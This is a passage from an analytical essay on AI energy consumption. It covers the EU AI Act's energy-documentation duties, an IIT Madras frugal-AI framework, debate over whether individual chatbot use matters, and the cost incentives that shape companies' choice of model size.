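The report's estimates for the whole world are less reliable than its experiments. It puts ChatGPT's consumption at roughly 310 GWh a year, based on a billion queries a day at 0.34 Wh each, but those numbers come to 124 GWh. It also estimates that explaining concepts to ChatGPT's users, at 350 million requests a day, uses as much electricity as 38,000 British households. It assumes 7.4 kWh a day per household, which works out to 0.8 Wh per request. That is more than twice Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh for ChatGPT, although the model tested has only 8 billion parameters. The difference is probably because the researchers ran the model on their own hardware instead of in a busy data centre.

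Verdadero and colleagues recommend public funding for efficient AI, energy labels like those on household appliances, and rules that favour efficient models when governments buy AI. Their report doesn't commit even UNESCO to these measures. UNESCO's member states had already adopted a non-binding Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in 2021, which asks them to ensure that AI developers favour methods that use less data, energy and other resources.

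### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on AI. Since August 2025 it has required developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, to document each model's energy consumption. A developer that doesn't know the figure may estimate it from the computing resources used. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they are powerful enough to pose what the law calls a systemic risk.

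Developers have to give this documentation to the European Commission's AI Office or a national authority on request, but they don't have to publish it. They must give separate information to companies that build products on their models, but it doesn't have to include energy use. So people choosing between two closed models couldn't compare their energy use, although officials could.

The documentation may not be much use for comparing how much energy models use in inference. Under a voluntary code of practice, which most large developers signed, companies are asked to report the energy used in training but only a benchmarked amount of computation for inference. The same amount of computation can take very different amounts of electricity, depending for instance on how busy the chip is.

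The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can inspect models, restrict access to them, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks up the changes article by article. The amendments postponed several parts of the law, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). They did not change the core duties of general-purpose model developers, according to Your AI Reference (2026).

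None of this obliges anyone to build or choose a smaller model. The Act requires the Commission to request technical standards on energy-efficient development and to report by August 2028 on whether binding measures are needed. In October 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, closed an inquiry into the energy consumption of general-purpose models and encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's aims on energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026).

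The Commission has also proposed a sustainability label for data centres, ahead of minimum performance standards, as Holt (2026) reports in *The EU will force data centers to disclose their energy and water*. The label would rate the building, so a data centre could earn a good rating while running needlessly large models.

### The IIT Madras framework

In the framework for frugal AI that the Indian Institute of Technology Madras published in November 2026, Ravindran and colleagues reverse the usual burden of proof. A team writes down its limits on power, bandwidth, devices and money before it looks at any model. It must then show why a smaller model, a simple rule or a paper form would not do the job. During use, it records the energy, cost and computation behind each useful result.

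They give the example of advice for farmers. A decision tree could diagnose a crop disease from soil data, and generative AI would be needed only to explain the diagnosis in Tamil, which a small language model could do.

The framework's limit on total use is stricter than AFNOR's suggestions. Every programme would declare an absolute ceiling on the resources it uses and report its use against that ceiling, because "efficiency gains that are spent on volume are not frugality". But the proposed policy covers only publicly funded AI, sets no figures, and has no penalty for exceeding the ceiling. The framework is a university white paper, so it will bind nobody unless Indian governments adopt it, for instance in their rules for buying AI.

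Ravindran and colleagues also propose recording every case in which an organisation used a leading model when a smaller one would have been enough. These records would show how often people choose a model that is too large, evidence that most of the debate lacks.

### Whether one person's choice matters

Andy Masley, a writer on AI and the environment, argues that people shouldn't worry about their personal use of chatbots. In *A short summary of my argument that using ChatGPT isn't bad*, Masley describes people who wanted to buy chatbot access for large organisations and were refused because of concern about the impact of individual prompts. Masley thinks this concern distracts from choices that affect the climate far more.

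Someone who sends 50 prompts a day at Google's 0.24 Wh each uses 12 Wh, about 0.16% of the 7.4 kWh that a British household uses a day. That is 4.4 kWh a year. Generating it on the average grid that supplies Google's data centres would emit about 1.5 kg of carbon dioxide, as much as burning a sixth of a gallon of petrol. Switching to a smaller model would save only part of that.

The conclusion holds even with much higher estimates. In Kellogg Insight's *Should I Feel Guilty about Using AI?* (2025), Matthew Roling of Northwestern University puts a single query at about five grams of carbon, roughly 60 times the figure above. At that rate the same person would emit 91 kg a year, equal to about ten gallons of petrol. Roling still concludes that companies and regulators should bear the burden, not users. Hannah Ritchie, head of research at Our World in Data, looked at the figures for individual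 use and wrote "I have stopped worrying about it", as Willison (2025) quotes in *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT?*

The usual reply is that data centres exist because people use them. Heatmap describes their energy use as a function of the millions of queries users submit. On this view, it makes no sense to excuse each prompt as tiny and then blame the industry for the total.

Adding up the prompts doesn't make the reply much stronger, though, because short chats use less than 1% of data centres' electricity, according to the IEA's calculation. Masley, quoted by dantaylorwatt, similarly claims that AI's energy demand would not noticeably change if everyone stopped using chatbots.

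The reply is more persuasive about money. A $20-a-month chatbot subscription costs $240 a year. If the company spent all of that on computing, it would use 96 kWh, at the 0.4 kWh per dollar implied by typical chip rental prices. That is more than 20 times what the subscriber's own prompts use. The company might use that computing for other customers, training or experiments. A subscription can therefore contribute far more to AI's growth than the prompts do, though 96 kWh is only about 4% of a British household's yearly electricity.

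If a typical chat uses 0.24 Wh and an agent session uses 27 times as much, as in the CLEER estimates, 20 agent sessions a day would use 130 Wh, or 1.8% of the household's electricity. For a programmer who runs several agents all day, the choice of model could matter as much as some household habits.

*A few meta points on my posts on AI and the environment*, by Masley, recommends comparing a person's AI use with the rest of their footprint, and the AI industry with other industries. This is sensible, but it only addresses what individuals should do about their own emissions. Transformer's *We're getting the argument about AI's environmental impact all wrong* accepts that the impact of a single query is negligible and focuses on the industry's future growth. Users can influence that growth more by pressing companies for data, as the academic Cal Innes urges in *Academics should not feel guilty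 about AI use's environmental impact*, than by switching models. Developers, purchasing managers and others who choose models for other people can save far more energy by choosing a smaller one.

### What companies gain from each choice

For a company that automates a large volume of simple work, the strongest reason to choose a small model is money, and the energy saving is a side effect. Suppose its software sends a million requests a day and each answer takes 500 tokens. At OpenAI's prices of $30 per million output tokens for Sol and $1.20 for Luna, the answers would cost $15,000 a day with Sol and $600 with Luna, a difference of $14,400. If the switch saved 0.3 Wh per request, the electricity saved would be worth about $24 a day at 8 cents per kWh.

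The Green Software Foundation's *Use right-sized and energy-efficient AI models*, a voluntary guide for developers, adds that testing smaller models takes effort and money.

The incentive is reversed for an employee working with a chatbot. The price difference between Sol and Luna is about 1.4 cents per answer, which someone paid $60 an hour earns in less than a second. If the better model saves even a second of checking, it is worth the extra money to the employer, regardless of how much electricity it uses.

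Sellers have mixed incentives as well. A company that charges by the token earns more when customers choose its largest model or when the model writes longer answers. A company that charges a flat monthly fee, or nothing, pays for every extra token itself, so it gains by answering with a small model whenever users won't notice. Chip shortages strengthen this incentive.
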